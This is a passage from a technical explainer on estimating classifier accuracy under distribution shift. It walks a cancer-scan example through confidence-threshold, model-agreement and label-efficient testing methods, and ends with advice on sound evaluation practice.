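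Suppose a detector predicts cancer whenever a scan shows a dark spot. In the original study, half of the scans show cancer, and the spot appears in 90% of the cancer scans and 30% of the healthy ones, so the detector is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 36% of scans have the spot, compared with 60% in the study. If the probability of cancer for a scan with or without the spot is the same as before (covariate shift), the detector is 83% accurate. If cancer is rarer there but the spot is as common as before among cancer scans and among healthy ones (label shift), 10% of the patients have cancer, and the detector is 72% accurate. More unlabeled scans would not show which shift occurred.

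Every method therefore assumes something about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on the problem still relies mostly on strong assumptions about where the shift comes from.

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Run the model on labeled source examples, and record its error rate and its confidence in each prediction.
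2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of these examples below it as the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabeled target examples. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

If the detector gets 20% of the study's scans wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of all the scans, then the threshold is 0.7. If 35% of the new hospital's scans fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy there is 65%. Some predictions below the threshold can be correct, as long as an equal number above it are wrong, both before and after the shift.

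An example with the bright border shows when this works. Suppose the lesion contributes between 0 and 4 points toward the right diagnosis, spread evenly, and the border adds 2 points to whichever diagnosis it suggests. In the study, the border is misleading in 20% of scans. The detector gets half of those wrong because the lesion contributes less than 2 points, so its error is 10%. If confidence is the size of the winning diagnosis's lead, 10% of scans also fall below a threshold of 1 point, so the estimated error is correct. At a new hospital where the border misleads in 60% of scans, the true error and the estimate both rise to 30%.

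Now suppose the new hospital has a weaker scanner, so the lesion contributes only 0 to 2 points, while the border is misleading as often as before. The detector now gets all the misleading scans wrong, so its error is 20%, but the method still estimates 10%. Garg and colleagues prove that the method is right in the first kind of case and show that it can overestimate accuracy in the second.

In their experiments, the entropy-based version was off by 0.8 points on average for natural shifts from ImageNet, after they had adjusted the model's confidence on source data. It did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as breeds of dog that were not in the training data. Its average error on four datasets of this type was between 7 and 18 points. A new subtype of tumor would be a similar change for the radiologists.

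### Using agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several models instead of one. As described earlier, accuracies before and after a shift often lie close to a line once researchers rescale the axes. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie close to almost the same line. Labels are needed to measure accuracy but not agreement, so a team can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it for accuracy:

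$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $a$ and $b$ come from the agreement rates. For satellite images from later years, the agreement rates gave $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. With these values, a network with 80% accuracy on the earlier images should have 75.2% on the later ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 73.8%.

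The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimates from a refined version that also uses each model's agreement with the others. An $R^2$ near 1 means the agreement rates lie close to a line.

| Shift | $R^2$ of the agreement line | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
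| Satellite images, later years | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Animals, new cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

Both methods did badly on the tissue images, the case closest to the radiologists' own. With the agreement method, a team can at least check for signs of failure without labels, by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. The method also doesn't require many separately trained networks, since saved versions from a single training run gave estimates that were off by 2.2 points on one CIFAR-10 shift and 3.6 on an ImageNet shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) confirms that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every shift.

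Both methods also start from the model's accuracy on source data. If the radiologists measure that accuracy on 100 scans, its uncertainty of 8 points carries over into the estimate.

Labeling a few scans from the new hospital may therefore be the better choice. For a model that is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate from 100 randomly chosen, labeled scans is off by 3.2 points on average, and about 34 scans would match the agreement method's 5.5-point error on tissue. Estimating accuracy this way also requires no assumption about the shift.

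### Getting more out of a few test labels

Unlabeled data can also make a small labeled test more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that several classifiers give each example. The method fits a statistical model of how these scores are distributed within each class, infers the probable labels of the unlabeled examples, and measures accuracy on all the examples together. With 20 to 100 labeled examples and 1,000 unlabeled ones, its estimates had on average about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labeled examples alone. The method assumes that both sets come from the same population, and it works best when the classes form well-separated groups of scores. If the scores grouped scans by hospital, the method could fail in the same way as semi-supervised training.

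*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) avoids that risk by using a second model's predictions only to correct the error rate measured on human labels. Suppose specialists label 100 random scans from the new hospital and find that the detector got 22% wrong. Judged by the second model's labels, the detector got 20% of those 100 scans wrong but only 15% of all the hospital's scans. The sample was apparently 5 points harder than average, so the corrected error is 17%.

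The second model can be biased without biasing the result, because its average error on the whole collection cancels out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction, scaling the correction optimally multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.8$, 100 labels would be as informative as about 280. If the second model is poor, applying the full correction can add noise, and applying half of it is safer.

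The method also chooses which scans to label, favoring those likely to affect the estimate most. It then gives less weight to the scans it was more likely to pick, so the result still represents the whole hospital. In tests on image and tabular data, it estimated error more accurately than existing methods. *CollabEval* (2026) instead uses other models' scores on the same test, and reports confidence intervals more than 20% narrower when labels are few.

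### Warning signs during semi-supervised training

Accuracy on a clean test set might also miss damage from unsuitable unlabeled data. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, propose four measures to track during training. One is the average entropy of the predictions on unlabeled examples. Another is the distance between labeled and pseudo-labeled examples of the same class in the network's outputs. A third checks whether the labeled and unlabeled losses push the final layer's weights in the same direction. The fourth, the class concentration index, gave the clearest signal:

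$$\text{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \ln(K\bar p_c)$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability that the model gives class $c$ on unlabeled data. The index is 0 if the model uses all $K$ classes equally and $\ln K$, or 2.3 for ten classes, if it uses only one.

Chen and colleagues trained FixMatch with 40 CIFAR-10 labels and 50,000 suitable unlabeled images, then added 50,000 unsuitable ones.

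| Added images | Accuracy (%) | Class concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 0.14 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.5 | 0.55 |
| Photographs from STL-10 | 63.4 | 0.15 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 62.5 | 0.23 |

They interpret the first two rows as hidden damage, since the index almost quadruples while accuracy barely changes. But the increase could be harmless. House numbers make up half of the unlabeled set, so a model that classified every CIFAR-10 photograph correctly would still score 0.63 if it put all the house numbers in one class. By the paper's measure, house numbers passed FixMatch's confidence threshold only about 3% as often as suitable images, so few of them affected training. By contrast, the index barely changed for the STL-10 photographs, which lowered accuracy by 8 points.

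The reported accuracy is also each model's best at any point in training, whereas the four measures are averaged over the end of training. Some of the damage might therefore show up in the final accuracy, without any new measure.

The tests covered four semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, and FixMatch alone on CIFAR-100, with five random seeds each. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a high index predicts failure under distribution shift or attack. The index also assumes that all classes are equally common, so if 5% of routine scans show cancer, even a perfect detector would score 0.49 out of a possible 0.69. The radiologists could use a sudden change in the index as a reason to inspect their unlabeled data, but not as a measure of robustness.

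### What a careful test needs

Oliver and colleagues argued that a validation set has to come out of the same label budget as the training set. When the validation set is small, the winning setting's score is too high. A team that tries 20 equally good settings on 100 validation labels and keeps the highest-scoring one will overestimate its accuracy by about 7 points if the results vary independently, and by less if the models make similar mistakes. The final score should therefore come from labels that were not used to choose the setting.

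The supervised baseline needs the same labels, pretrained model and number of tuning attempts as the method under test. Otherwise the comparison may only measure differences in these resources.

Averages also hide the cases that matter most, such as an unlucky support set or high mismatch, so Jia and colleagues report the worst level as well as the mean. Because a team seldom knows the real proportion of unseen classes, He and colleagues recommend testing several. Worst-case scores also need error bars, because sampling noise can lower them. If a detector is 80% accurate at each of ten hospitals and the team tests 50 scans from each, the lowest score will be around 71% by chance alone.

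A model's measured robustness to attacks depends on how strong the tester makes them. A standard set of attacks like the one behind RobustBench is a useful minimum, even though some scores on that leaderboard are inflated. The tester should also design an attack with full knowledge of the defense, including any filter on the training data. Several of the poisoning defenses described earlier have not been tested this way. The number of samples tested also matters, since an attack that fails on all 100 randomly chosen scans could still succeed on up to 3% of scans in general.
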